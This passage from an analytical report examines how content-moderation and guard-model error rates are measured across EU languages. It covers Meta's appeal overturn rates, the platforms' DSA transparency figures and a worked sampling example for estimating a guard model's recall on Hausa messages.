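Suppose 20% of automatic removals are wrong in both Italian and Slovenian. If Meta reverses 80% of the wrong removals in Italian and 25% in Slovenian, the overturn rates are 16% and 5%. The error rate in Slovenian would then appear to be less than a third of the Italian rate, only because fewer errors were discovered, perhaps because fewer users appealed. In the same period, Facebook received fewer than one complaint for every ten pieces of ordinary user content it removed.

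Overturn rates also depend on the type of content. After complaints, Facebook restored 55% of the contested items that it had removed for nudity or sexual activity, but only 12% of those removed as hateful conduct. A language in which nudity makes up more of the removals could therefore have a higher overturn rate because of errors on photographs, which don't involve language. Meta doesn't publish the number of removals behind each language's rate, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. This matters most for small languages such as Irish and Maltese.

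Even a perfectly measured overturn rate would cover only wrongful removals, not missed harm. It is closest to the share of flags that are wrong (one minus precision). If Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Maltese, as it once had none for hostile speech in Hebrew, the overturn rate for Maltese would not reveal the gap.

Meta's overall rate across Facebook and Instagram is 4.1%, lower than the rate for any single language. It probably includes many decisions that the language table leaves out, such as the automatic closure of more than 100 million Facebook accounts. A reader who saw only the overall rate would underestimate how often Facebook restored posts in each official EU language.

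### Accuracy figures from eight platforms

The EU has since introduced a common format, which requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025.

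As with the guard models' scores on RTP-LX, the platforms' accuracy, precision and recall together reveal what share of the tested items was harmful. Solving the same equations for that share, h, gives

h = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The table gives the reported figures in percent, the value of h that they imply, and how each platform broke them down.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items | Breakdown |
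|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 | About 1% or less | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 | Under 2% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 | About 7% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 | About 74% | None |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 | No possible value | Countries |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 | About 96% | Countries |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 | About 75% | 7 languages |
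| YouTube (user content) | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 | About 1% | Countries |

X, Snapchat and TikTok have far higher recall figures than Facebook, but the figures may not be comparable. If TikTok's three figures come from the same items, about 96% of those items were harmful, which can't be true of ordinary uploads. TikTok may have measured its classifiers on content that people or software had already flagged, and recall on such content leaves out the harm that went unnoticed. Facebook's figures fit a test on ordinary posts, where harm is rare, so its 52% may be less misleading.

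Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over countries or taken them from different tests.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its automated systems caught only one or two of every 1,000 harmful items, while its recall for advertisements was 99.96%. The first figure may be so low because YouTube counted only the harmful user content that it removed without human involvement.

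Facebook's accuracy of 100% is compatible with missing almost half of all harmful posts. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are harmful. With a recall of 52% and a precision of 96%, the classifier misses 480 harmful posts and wrongly flags about 22 harmless ones. That makes 502 errors in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.95%. The precision figure is also hard to interpret. Meta would get the same figure by subtracting an overturn rate of about 4% from 100%. If Meta calculated it this way, it counted every wrongful removal it never reversed as correct.

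Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. Trujillo and colleagues list LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by language, but elsewhere in the paper they say its figures are broken down by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content and used countries instead. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German speakers, so it can't show whether a classifier treats one of these groups worse than the others.

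Outside researchers can't fill the gap from the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The eight platforms added about 630 million entries in those six months, but the DSA doesn't require entries to include the language of the moderated content, as *Trading nuance for scale* points out. The database also conflicts with the reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 0.17 million of them in the database.

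### What field records and benchmarks each leave out

Records of services in use contain events that a benchmark can't reproduce, such as the tenfold rise in cases during the 2021 crisis, the mistaken blocklist entry, and the strikes that remained against users after wrongful removals. They also involve real messages, in the dialects, spellings and mixtures of languages that people use.

The main weakness of data from services in use is that missed harm is hard to measure, because usually nobody labels the messages that a classifier lets through. Complaints fill only part of this gap, and they come from a self-selected group. The European Commission says that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own systems. The 30% figure isn't the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal decisions they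 think are wrong.

Complaints about missed harm are no more representative. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Complaints about hate speech came mainly from France, followed by Belgium and Italy. This may be because platforms miss more hate speech in those countries, or because more people there know the centre exists.

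Chatbot users have even fewer ways to leave a record when they are blocked. Social media users in the EU can appeal when a platform removes their post, but when a guard model blocks a prompt, the user often sees only a refusal and may not know that a classifier was involved. An operator that wants to know how its guard model treats Hausa speakers will therefore have to sample its own traffic.

Suppose the service receives a million Hausa messages a month, and the guard model flags 2,000 of them. Native speakers check 200 flagged messages and find 100 harmful, so the guard model caught about 1,000 harmful messages. They also check 5,000 of the messages it let through and find five harmful, which suggests that it missed about 1,000. Its recall is therefore about 50%. Because the estimate of missed messages is based on only five harmful ones, its 95% interval is wide, from about 430 to 2,300.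 Recall could therefore be from 30% to 70%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the flagged sample.

A benchmark with 200 harmful Hausa prompts would give a narrower interval with far less work. If the guard model flagged 100 of them, the interval for its recall would be 43% to 57%. But that interval would apply only to prompts like those in the benchmark, and checking whether Hausa speakers write that way requires a sample of real messages.
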